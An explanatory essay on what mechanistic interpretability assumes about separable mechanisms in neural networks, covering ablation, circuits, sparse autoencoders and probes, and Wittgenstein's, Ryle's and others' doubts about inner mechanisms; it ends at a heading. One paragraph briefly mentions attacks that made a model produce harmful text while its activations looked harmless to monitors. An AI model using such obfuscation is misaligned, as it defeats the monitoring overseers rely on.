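# Does mechanistic interpretability assume that neural networks have separable mechanisms?

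## What separable mechanisms are, and what interpretability research assumes about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a network does, and nobody writes down the resulting procedure. Researchers therefore work backwards from the trained network, dividing its computation into parts and trying to say what each part contributes. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name to Chris Olah, who used it in a series of posts that began in 2020 to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels in an image that most influenced a classifier's output.

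Interpretability results can only be as good as the way researchers divide the network into parts. A mechanic can test a car's fuel pump without thinking about the radiator, because the two do different jobs and affect each other little. A trained network may have parts like that, or every part may do a little of everything, in which case a researcher who names a part's job has named only one of many. How far researchers assume that networks have separate parts depends on what "separable mechanisms" means, and people use the phrase for several quite different claims.

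### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then reads the vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

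Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can bring information from a name at the start of a sentence to the last word. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function and adds its output back to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The weights used in all these sums stay fixed once training ends, while the numbers the sums produce, called activations, change with the input text.

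All the heads and neurons write into the same stream, and any later component can read what any earlier one wrote. Nothing in the architecture separates one function from another, so any separate mechanisms in a trained network come from training.

A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents, such as a word being a verb or a sentence being in French. Researchers also use "feature" for whatever inside the network represents that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a representation's content and the second its vehicle. Early work looked for features in single neurons and found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, reports the same of attention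 heads. Whole layers are no better as units, because they are too coarse and some representations seem to span several of them.

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to many features is superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. If each feature is active only rarely, the network can give every feature its own nearly perpendicular direction, and the small overlaps seldom matter. Each neuron then helps represent many features.

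A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. Induction heads are a well-known example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B because some heads locate an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it.

To test whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what fails. In a related method, activation patching, they replace the part's output with the value it takes on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues describe running a model on "the capital of France is" while inserting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If inserting a part's activations shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that part carries information about the country. The swap doesn't show which parts carry information that both prompts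 share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Mechanisms and nearly decomposable systems

Philosophers of science mostly agree on what the word "mechanism" means. Under the standard definition, which Franklin-Hall (2016) quotes from Machamer and colleagues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, a mechanism consists of entities or activities organised so that they regularly bring about some change. Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or a task into sub-tasks, to explain it.

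On that definition every neural network is a mechanism, since its neurons and weights together produce its text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every network also has a trivial explanation, the full record of its arithmetic on a given input. This record amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output, but it is useless to a human reader. Researchers want to divide the network into parts that a person can understand a few at a time.

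In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) described systems for which such a division exists. He called them nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example, summarised in Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, is an insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Heat passes quickly between the cubicles of one room and slowly between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost as if it stood alone in the short run, and the other rooms affect it in the long run only in aggregate, through something like their average temperature. An engineer can study one room without tracing every exchange of heat in the building. Simon warned that complex systems without this kind of structure might largely escape human understanding, because an analyst would have to follow the interactions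 of all their elementary parts.

Two hypothetical networks illustrate the difference. Each scores 100 on some task and has two parts, A and B, that a researcher can remove.

| Invented network | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Parts that back each other up | 2 | 2 | 50 |

In the first network, the loss from removing both parts equals the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. In the second, a researcher who removed one part at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both cuts the score in half. The difference between the joint loss and the sum of the single losses measures how much the parts interact. It is 0 in the first network and 46 in the second. A nearly decomposable network can have nonzero differences, as long as they are small.

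The opposite mistake is also possible. If A passes its result to B, and B is useless without it, then removing either one might lower the score by 50 points, and removing both might also lower it by only 50 (these numbers are invented too). The two separate losses would then add up to twice the loss from removing both.

The scores so far concern a single task, but separability involves at least two functions. It means that a researcher can disable one and leave the others working. If removing A lowered a network's arithmetic score by 10 points without affecting its French score, and removing another part did the reverse, arithmetic and French would be separable, at least to the extent of that damage.

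### Five claims under one phrase

Someone who says that a network has separable mechanisms may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input sparsity | The network uses only some of its parts on any one input | Every part contributes to every output |
| Separability | A researcher can disable one function and leave others working | Every cut that removes French also damages arithmetic |
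| Localisation | A function sits in identifiable pieces, such as certain neurons or heads | The function weakens slightly wherever one cuts, and nowhere by much |
| Uniqueness | Only one division into parts is correct | Two different divisions account for the behaviour equally well |
| Psychological correspondence | The parts match everyday kinds, such as a belief or an intention | The parts do clear jobs for which ordinary language has no word |

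Most inferences from one of these to another are invalid. For example, input sparsity does not imply that capabilities can be removed separately. Suppose a network has 100 parts and uses 5 of them on any input. Its arithmetic problems might still use all 100 between them, and so might its French sentences, in which case nobody could remove arithmetic without also removing some French. Capabilities can also be separately removable without input sparsity. A network might run every part on every input, with one half handling grammar and the other half tone, and a researcher could delete either half cleanly.

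Localisation and separability can also occur without each other. Two functions can be in the same six heads, in which case a researcher can find both but can't remove either one alone. Localised functions are separable only if they are in different pieces of the network and the rest of the network doesn't depend much on the piece that the researcher removes. Conversely, superposition allows a function to occupy a direction that runs across all the neurons of a layer. Deleting that direction could disable the function and hardly affect anything else, although no neuron belongs specifically to that function. Separability still implies localisation if directions count as pieces of the network. But a claim about directions is much weaker than a claim about neurons and heads, and much of the older work on networks was aimed at the stronger claim.

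Uniqueness neither implies separability nor follows from it. A mechanical watch has an obviously right parts list, but removing almost any wheel from its gear train stops the whole watch. A firm's accounts divide equally cleanly by department or by product, and an auditor can remove one entry under either scheme without affecting the rest.

Psychological correspondence requires some division into parts, since there must be something to match, but none of the other four claims implies it. One example from Sharkey and colleagues is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Correspondence would not imply separability either. A network might have a state that deserves to be called a belief because it drives the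 right sort of behaviour, even if there were no way to delete that belief without losing neighbouring beliefs.

### What researchers say they assume

Interpretability researchers commit firmly to decomposition in their papers, but they are much less settled on the stronger claims and openly disagree about uniqueness. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of "mechanistic", and only the narrowest technical use requires a researcher to find causal mechanisms. A broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals, and the other two refer to a research community and to interpretability as a whole. A lot of work called "mechanistic" therefore carries no commitment to mechanisms.

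Sharkey and colleagues' review is a good guide to the mainstream view because it collects the opinions of researchers from many groups. They describe reverse engineering as breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and then testing those hypotheses. Their stated aim is to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation", and they treat how best to carve a network "at its joints" as an open question. Studying a part in isolation is informative only if the part does roughly the same thing within the whole network, so the aim assumes near-decomposability. The talk of joints suggests that the divisions already exist in the network, and that researchers discover them rather than choose them.

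The body of the review is more cautious than the metaphor. It says that the field lacks a satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may turn out to be a useful fiction. It also acknowledges problems with the sparse autoencoder, the most popular tool for finding better parts. Researchers train this small extra network to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction stands for one feature. The rewriting loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Dictionaries from general pretraining text tend to lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests,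 while dictionaries from chat transcripts have one.

Results like these count against sparse autoencoders. It is harder to say whether they count against separable mechanisms, since a poor tool and a network without such mechanisms would produce the same results. Sparse autoencoders also decompose activations, whereas any mechanisms would lie in the weights that produce those activations. This complaint has led some researchers to decompose the weights directly. One such method, adversarial parameter decomposition, explicitly assumes that networks are modular.

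A further tension in the review comes from a hypothesis it calls fundamental to deep learning, that shared computation lets networks generalise to inputs they never saw in training. Sharing makes a mechanism worth finding because one explanation then covers many inputs. But a computation that many inputs share may well serve many tasks too, and the more tasks use it, the harder it is for a researcher to remove one task's machinery without affecting the others.

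Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its learned internal structure, and that the researcher's job is to extract it. They call this idealised account the ur-explanation, and use it to distinguish two standards. A researcher's account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. In an appendix, they add that ur-explanations are unique.

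Their argument adapts the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which holds that the predictive success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Networks predict well, so their internal representations probably correspond to something real. Likewise, an account that correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer probably comes close to the ur-explanation. This gives some support to the idea that there is structure to find, but far less to the idea that only one explanation is correct. Two accounts could match the activations at every layer equally well and still group them into different parts, and their predictive success would give no reason to prefer either. The definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't distinguish them either, because it compares activations and not groupings.

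Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, and endorse a maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Perhaps there is a single target with many useful descriptions. In that case, its uniqueness matters little in practice, because researchers only ever work with the descriptions.

Neither paper gives much support to psychological correspondence. Sharkey and colleagues recommend reverse engineering because a network's concepts may be unfamiliar. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for "alien concepts", which a network uses but no human can grasp. They treat the claim that such concepts are rare as a conjecture that the field needs but has not proved. Even if the conjecture is true, a concept that people can learn to understand may not be one they already use to describe each other.

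Some critics call the field's working assumption the "causal-mechanistic paradigm": the belief that researchers can decompose an AI system into smaller causal components by analysing its computational structure, and then reconstruct precise explanations of its behaviour from those components. They object that networks can carry out the same function in many different ways, which philosophers call multiple realisability. As evidence, they cite experiments in which attackers optimised inputs so that a model still produced harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitors. If harmfulness can take many forms inside a network, finding one of them does not locate the concept. This is a fair objection to localisation, but it is weaker for networks in ordinary use, because the attackers deliberately made the activations misleading.

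Williams and colleagues accept mechanistic explanation but reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". Their main example is feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder yields a few broad features or many narrow ones depending on the experimenter's settings. Researchers have no principled reason to prefer either. They often regard this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues argue that it is one only if we expect a single right answer. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. On this view, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

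The analogy does not fully support the conclusion. Organs contain cells, so a believer in uniqueness can accept one correct division at each level. Feature splitting may also be compatible with uniqueness if the narrow features nest inside the broad ones, as breeds nest inside "dog". Refuting uniqueness requires divisions that cut across each other, like the accounts by department and by product. Still, pluralism looks like the safer default, because researchers who drop uniqueness lose very little. They can go on decomposing networks and report which decomposition they used. They would lose much more by dropping near-decomposability. If everything in a network interacts strongly with everything else, having a choice of divisions does not help, because each one leaves out most of what matters.

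Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation without localised parts counts as mechanistic. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, define mechanistic explanation by localisation and decomposition, and argue that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. If they are right, philosophers must either broaden the term or accept that biology has explanations of another kind. The choice is partly about terminology, but it also matters for research on networks, because it may still be possible to explain what a network does when localisation fails.

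### What the methods need

We can learn what interpretability researchers assume from what they write about their assumptions, and also from what would have to be true for their experiments to support their conclusions. The assumptions the experiments need differ a lot from method to method.

A researcher who ablates a component and infers its function from the damage assumes that the other components carry on as before. But later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, an effect known as self-repair, and the damage then understates what the missing one was doing. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can also put the network into a state it never encountered in training, which may itself cause the damage. Simon's building is a misleading analogy here. Its rooms look independent in the short run because heat takes time to cross a wall, whereas in a transformer the layers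 above an ablated head receive the altered stream within the same pass and respond at once. Ablation can therefore rely only on the interactions between components being weak, which researchers need to measure, for instance by removing components in pairs.

Work on task circuits requires more assumptions. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and collect examples of it, treat the network as a graph whose nodes are typically heads and MLP blocks, and patch nodes and connections to find the ones that matter. They judge the resulting circuit by how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour (faithfulness), whether it includes anything unnecessary, and whether it leaves out anything important. Researchers assume that mechanisms are localised in the nodes they choose, and, in choosing a task, that what people regard as one task is one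 job for the network, with one mechanism behind it.

There are reasons to doubt that networks in general have a mechanism per task. Miller and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that a circuit's performance varies widely between examples of the same task, so it can approximate the network well on average but badly on a given input. The average might hide two mechanisms that each handle some of the examples. Circuit searches that maximise the task score also tend to miss backup components and components that work against the task. The published circuits are a skewed sample too, because researchers have mostly chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, and attempts on less convenient tasks have been less successful.

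Training a sparse autoencoder requires other assumptions, namely that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at a time, which is a form of input sparsity. It doesn't require assuming that a function sits in particular neurons or that one can delete a function safely. The dictionary treats features as an unordered collection, so it may still be a poor guide if the features are related to one another in a structured way.

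Probes assume the least about separable mechanisms. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple function can read. This can happen even if every part of the network is involved in everything it does, or if there are many competing ways to divide the network into parts. However, a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, decoded the truth of statements from a language model's activations and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that suits its content.

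Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three conditions for activations to represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can show. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance on the relevant task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the input, so that inserting the pattern for a property the input lacks should lead the network to treat the input as having it. Testing the second and third conditions requires intervening on the network. A researcher who removes a feature, rather than only reading it, makes the assumption behind ablation that the rest of the network carries on much as before.

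## Wittgenstein's seeds: could thought have no inner mechanism?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to divide up the order inside a network, but nearly all of them assume that there is some. They reason that if a model reliably answers arithmetic questions correctly, something inside it must account for that. Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge in the 1930s and 1940s, doubted whether the same inference holds for people. He suggested that a person might think, remember and talk in an orderly way without any matching order in the brain.

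He made two other complaints about inner mechanisms, which are easy to confuse with that one. He argued that when we say people can read or know the alphabet, we don't mean anything about what goes on inside them. He also argued that we can't learn what a mechanism ought to do from even a full description of it. A trained network is a good test of all three complaints because researchers can inspect every weight in it, and nobody can do anything comparable with a brain.

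### The seeds

The seeds appear in §608 of *Zettel*, a collection of remarks that Wittgenstein's editors published after his death. Klagge's *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality* traces the remark to a typescript that Wittgenstein dictated in late 1947. Wittgenstein grants that when he talks or writes, a system of impulses runs out from his brain and correlates with his words. But he asks why that system should continue "further in the direction of the centre", and why its order should not arise out of chaos. He then imagines plants whose seeds always produce the kind of plant they came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. To work out which plant a seed would produce, one would have to know the seed's history, because its structure would not be enough.

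In *On the Origin and Compilation of 'Cause and Effect'*, Van Gennip describes an earlier and more explicit version of the seed example from a 1937 manuscript. No examination finds a difference between the seeds of plant A and plant B, yet A seeds always grow into A plants and B seeds into B plants. We want to reply that the seeds must differ, because a seed's origin can't be what makes it grow into one plant or the other. Wittgenstein answers that this "must" expresses an ideal that guides causal research, not something the research has discovered.

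After §608, Wittgenstein turns to memory. He recognises a man he saw years ago and remembers his name, and asks why anything must have remained in his nervous system in the meantime. He says that if a psychological regularity can exist without a matching physiological one, and this upsets our concepts of causality, then "it is high time they were upset". In §613 he asks why a law of nature should not connect the first and last states of a system without covering the states in between.

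His example in §612 comes closest to interpretability research. A man listens to a text and scribbles marks on a sheet of paper. Later he follows the marks with his eyes and recites the text. He can't do this without the sheet, and if someone changes or destroys part of it, he falters or gets stuck. But the marks are not writing, and no rule connects them with the words, so the paper doesn't contain the text. A researcher who ablated parts of the sheet would find that each one mattered, but she would be wrong to conclude that she had found where the words were stored.

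### Does orderly behaviour need matching order inside?

As an argument, the seed example goes roughly like this:

1. Thinking and remembering show themselves as regularities in what people say and do.
2. A law could connect an earlier state of a system with a later one and leave out the states in between.
3. So regularities in what people say and do don't guarantee matching regularities in their brains.
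4. Without a matching regularity, nobody could read a thought off a brain.

Therefore it may be impossible to investigate some psychological phenomena by studying the brain.

The claim that nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, two seeds could be exactly alike inside and still grow into different plants. On the weak version, differences between seeds cause them to grow differently, but no part of a seed matches any part of the plant. Real seeds are a counterexample to the strong version and a fair illustration of the weak one. A biologist can identify a species from the DNA in its seed, but she won't find a stretch of DNA for any particular leaf.

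Whether brains are like the imaginary seeds is an empirical question, and the evidence has mostly gone against Wittgenstein. Moses and colleagues (2019) recorded from the surface of people's brains and identified, in real time, which phrases from a limited set they were hearing or saying. That result alone is weak evidence against him, because he accepted that the brain sends out impulses that match what we say. Horikawa and colleagues (2013) studied people who weren't speaking. They trained a program to link brain activity with pictures people saw and with what sleepers reported on waking, then used it to predict some of the contents of dreams.

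Commentators have looked for less extreme readings of §608. In *Wittgenstein's remarks on technology and mental mechanisms* (2018), an article in the journal *Techné*, the philosopher Thomas Raleigh considers several and rejects them. One reading is that Wittgenstein meant only that there may be no single structure, or set of connection strengths, that is present whenever someone has a particular thought. Connection models, which represent the mind as a network of simple units, allow for this. Raleigh replies that connectionists have a flourishing research programme for explaining psychological phenomena, which fits poorly with the suggestion that physiology can't study them.

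Externalists offer another reading, but it fits the seeds poorly. They hold that what a person means depends partly on her surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A woman on Earth and her exact duplicate on that planet would mean different things by "water", and nobody could discover the difference by examining their brains. But Raleigh points out that the two women would still make the same sounds and move in the same ways under the same conditions. Wittgenstein's seeds, by contrast, grow into visibly different plants in the same soil. Radioactive atoms are also a poor model. Two identical atoms may decay at different times, but they have the same chance of decaying, whereas the two kinds of seed have different, reliable tendencies.

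Other readings hold that the passage is not mainly about the brain. McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, takes §608 to express a doctrine of emergence, on which organisms are more than the sum of their parts and philosophers should describe the order in thought as it emerges in a history. He disputes the common assumption that "the centre" means the neural centre. A Gestalt reading moves further from the brain. It holds that thought arises from the apparent chaos of human activities, much as an image can arise from a chaos of perceptions, and that Wittgenstein did not object to brain science. The lecture *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973) still takes the passage to concern the brain, and reads it as denying that thinking is any kind of process in the head, physical or ghostly.

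It is hard to interpret §608 as having nothing to do with the brain, since it opens with brain processes and mentions impulses leaving the brain, and the next remark draws a conclusion about physiology. Raleigh thinks it a mistake to play down how radical these remarks are, because Wittgenstein said openly that he was willing to upset our ideas of causality. But Raleigh also points to the *Blue Book*, dictated in the 1930s, where Wittgenstein accepted that thought takes place in the head, if experiments had established the correspondence between thoughts and brain processes. On Raleigh's account, Wittgenstein never quite made up his mind about inner mechanisms.

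### Copying a network's weights

The strong version of the seed argument fails for artificial networks. A transformer's weights and input together fix the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Random sampling and small differences in how chips round numbers can change the output, but neither depends on the network's past. Copying the weights to a new machine copies the abilities too, although the new machine has been through no training. The training history adds nothing to the prediction for anyone who has the weights and can run them, but it is still a useful guide for others. Someone who knows that a model was trained on French text can predict, without looking at its weights, that it will cope with French.

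Wittgenstein might well have agreed. In a remark from §614 that Klagge quotes, he imagines someone objecting that nobody would talk like this when examining the behaviour of a machine. He doesn't dispute this, but asks who says that an animal's body is a machine in this sense. An artificial network is that sort of machine, so on his own terms the strong version doesn't apply to networks.

The weak version may be true of neural networks. The weights as a whole account for everything a network does, but nothing in them has to match the categories we use to describe its behaviour. Suppose a model gives polite answers to 100 prompts through 100 different internal routes that have only the polite output in common. A researcher could explain every answer from the weights, but no regularity inside the model would match the regularity in its behaviour, as in the remark about memory. Networks that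 store many beliefs in the same weights raise a similar doubt about beliefs.

Researchers can investigate Wittgenstein's question about how far the order continues towards the centre by examining a network layer by layer. There must be some order at the output, because the final vector must favour polite words. Researchers can train probes on earlier and earlier layers to see where politeness stops being detectable. The answer will depend on how complicated a probe they allow, because a complicated enough probe could find politeness in the first layer by performing the computation of all the later layers itself. So "nothing corresponds" can only mean that nothing simple corresponds, and researchers have to decide what counts as simple.

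If the weak version held for arithmetic, it would count against both separability and psychological correspondence, because a cut that removed arithmetic and spared everything else would pick out something in the network that corresponds to arithmetic. But Wittgenstein's argument shows only that such a part might not exist. It gives no reason to expect that it doesn't, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

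### Reading-machines

The seed argument is about whether thought might lack an inner mechanism, but one interpretation of §608 reads the passage as an argument about concepts. According to *The Order of Thought. Wittgenstein on Artificial Intelligence and Brain-Processes*, a concept determines which neural structures would correspond to it, rather than being defined by them. This is close to Wittgenstein's separate argument about reading, which would apply even if every thought had a well-defined mechanism behind it.

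Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, uses "reading" to mean turning print into speech, with or without understanding. He compares a practised reader with a beginner who only pretends to read. When they say a particular word, the same thing may be going through both their minds. We feel that they must still differ, if not in consciousness then in the brain, so we say that two different mechanisms are at work. Wittgenstein replies in §156 that these mechanisms are "only hypotheses, models designed to explain, to sum up, what you observe".

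Wittgenstein then imagines a teacher who trains people to serve as reading-machines. An untrained pupil gets a word right by accident. Later he gets words right reliably, and the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless somebody lays down a definition, such as the first word in the first run of 50 correct ones. We could say that a real machine for turning marks into sounds began to read only once certain parts were connected by wires, but the change in the pupil was a change in his behaviour. In §149 Wittgenstein makes a related point about knowing the alphabet. If this knowledge were a state of some mental apparatus, there ought to be two ways of checking for it, and one of them would be to learn how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does.

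The argument can be put this way:

1. We judge whether people can read, or know the alphabet, by what they do and in what circumstances, and we need to know nothing about their insides.
2. What we go by in applying a word shows what the word means.

Therefore a particular inner mechanism is no part of what "reading" or "knowing the alphabet" means.

Raleigh admits that he finds these passages hard to interpret. But he suspects they rely on the false principle that if we can tell a description applies without knowing some fact, then that fact has nothing to do with whether it applies. People called glass fragile and salt soluble long before anyone knew about molecules, yet glass is fragile and salt is soluble because of their molecules. We often describe things by their dispositions because we don't know what causes those dispositions. So the ability to read may depend on a mechanism even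 if our concept of reading doesn't include one.

This seems right, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are separable. The basis of a glass pane's fragility is spread through the whole pane, so nobody could cut the fragility out and leave the rest of the glass as it was. Raleigh allows that a connectionist might find that the ability to read depends on connection strengths all over the brain, with no cleanly identifiable mechanism to isolate.

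Researchers can make both of the checks that §149 asks for on a neural network, but even full knowledge of its insides might not settle when it began to read. Suppose a developer saves the weights after every training step. If a circuit for turning print into sounds appeared abruptly at one step, she could say, as with the wires, that the network read only after that step. But if the ability grew a little at every step, she could no more say when reading began than the teacher could, and she would have to choose a threshold.

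None of this makes it harder to separate one ability from another. A researcher who wants to know whether she can remove a model's ability to read without removing its ability to do arithmetic needs a test for each, and the behavioural tests we already use for people are enough. The argument is a problem for claims of psychological correspondence, as when Azaria and Mitchell interpreted their probe as having found a model's beliefs.

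### Bank balances and parts of persons

Gilbert Ryle similarly attacked inner mechanisms in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he criticized what he called the para-mechanical hypothesis. He thought that once science had begun to explain bodies as machines, Descartes and his successors could not accept that minds were machines too, but they kept the same form of explanation. They took mental words to refer to hidden, immaterial causes that work much as cogs do. Ryle considered this a category mistake, which means treating a word as if it belonged to a different logical type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* adapts one of his examples, in which somebody infers from "She came home in a Chevrolet and a flood of tears" that she came home in two things. Ryle thought it just as absurd to count a person's mind and body as two items on one list.

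Daniel Dennett, who studied under Ryle, made the point by comparing beliefs to bank balances. A customer with £500 in the bank really has that money, and it affects what she can buy, but it would be foolish to ask which notes in the vault are hers. The comparison is a good argument against expecting to find a belief as an object in the brain. It is a much weaker argument against inner mechanisms, because banks also keep records. If a clerk deletes this customer's entry, her £500 disappears and the other customers' balances stay the same. The mechanism behind the balances can therefore be separable by account even though no balance is an object in the vault.

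In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used Wittgenstein's ideas to criticize brain scientists for writing that one part of the brain remembers and another decides. They call this the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They argue that our grounds for saying someone remembers or decides are what she says and does, and a part of the brain doesn't say or do such things. So these words make sense only for whole persons, or for creatures that behave enough like them. Dennett replied that scientists apply the words to parts in a weakened sense, and that this is harmless if it helps them predict what the parts will do.

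Even if Bennett and Hacker are right, their argument leaves explanation by parts mostly intact. The car, not its engine, overtakes a lorry, but the engine still explains how the car did it. Likewise, "knows" is the wrong verb if a researcher writes that an attention head "knows" which country the prompt mentions. She can instead make the claim her experiments test, which is that the head carries information about the country to the last word of the prompt and that the model gives wrong answers without the head.

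### What would count as a correct answer

Wittgenstein's remaining argument is that even when we know all about a machine's mechanism, the actual machine may not move as it is supposed to, because real parts bend, break off and melt. We forget this when we use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol of how the machine is supposed to move. If we know how the machine works, he writes in §193, its future movements seem to be in it already, like objects lying in a drawer.

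Raleigh finds the same idea in an earlier example about a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a paper roll. The holes in the roll can't simply mean whatever sounds the machine makes in response, since a pianola in bad condition produces hisses and bangs. Defining their meaning as the effect on a pianola in good condition doesn't solve the problem, because we can't say what good condition is unless we already know what the roll should produce.

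The steps are these:

1. To mean something, or to follow a rule, is to do something that one can get right or wrong.
2. A description of a mechanism covers what it does and what it would do, breakdowns included.
3. The description explains the wrong responses just as well as the right ones, and doesn't sort them.

Therefore no description of a mechanism says, on its own, what would count as correct.

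Raleigh finds this argument much more convincing than the one about seeds. He reads Wittgenstein as saying that whether a response is correct depends on the wider pattern it belongs to. Writing 1002 after 1000 is the right way to continue a series that goes up in twos because people have a practice of counting, which they use for understandable purposes and in which they accept correction. He adds that mechanisms may still help to explain how people take part in such practices, even though they can't determine which responses are correct.

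The argument applies equally to networks. In an invented example, two networks have identical weights, and both answer 4 when asked for 7 + 9. One developer was training her network to do arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock, where nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock, so its answer is right. The other was training his to do ordinary addition, so its answer is wrong. Because the networks' weights and activations are the same, even a complete decomposition would not reveal which answer was right.

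The difference lies in the histories, or in what people want the networks for. Wittgenstein's seeds are relevant here after all, because a network's history may help to settle whether what it does is a mistake, even though it can't change what the network will do once its weights are fixed. Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning, which she offered as an answer to Wittgenstein's problem, relies on history in this way. She holds that a state's content depends on its function, and that a history of selection gives it that function. Training looks a bit like such a history, but it doesn't always give the standard we want. Training on ordinary text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so where most people write the same falsehood, it rewards the model for repeating it.

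Researchers therefore supply the standards of correctness themselves. A circuit diagram can work like the drawing in §193. If a head labelled a copier does something else on a particular prompt, a researcher may say that it failed to copy, even though the label only summarized what it did on other prompts. And to call a state the network's belief that 7 + 9 = 16, a researcher has to decide what would make the state correct, and nobody can learn that from the weights. So the argument limits how far anyone can establish psychological correspondence by examining a network's internals.

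Claims about separability don't have to assume that the network was supposed to do anything. Saying that a cut "disabled" a function does imply this, but a researcher can instead compare the network before and after the cut and report that its answers to arithmetic questions have changed and its French has not. She can do that without knowing which of the answers were right, or whether the network meant anything by them.

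## A network that stores its beliefs all together

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built a network that seemed to behave somewhat like Wittgenstein's imaginary seeds. They trained it to tell true sentences about animals from false ones, and argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that no part of it stored any particular sentence. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.

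Ramsey and colleagues took no position on whether human memory works like this. They claimed only that a certain kind of connectionism would lead to eliminativism, the view that the things some theory describes don't exist. Chemists became eliminativists about phlogiston once they had a better theory of burning. But a better theory doesn't always lead to eliminativism. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and nobody concluded that planets don't exist. So Ramsey and colleagues had to argue that nothing in such a network is similar enough to a belief to count as one, and they admitted that this is a judgement call.

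### Propositional modularity

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues think it is committed to what they call propositional modularity, which combines three claims:

- Beliefs have content, and they have their typical causes and effects because of it. People who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.
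- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay as they were. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and having forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs cause behaviour and other beliefs, and one can be active while another is idle.

They illustrate the last claim with Inspector Clouseau. A butler tells him he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is usually a fact about which beliefs he used.

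Propositional modularity is therefore a strong form of psychological correspondence combined with separability. It doesn't require localisation. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a word processor that scatters the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses. A programmer who knew enough could still erase that sentence without changing the others, so the computer stores it discretely.

### Sixteen sentences and one more

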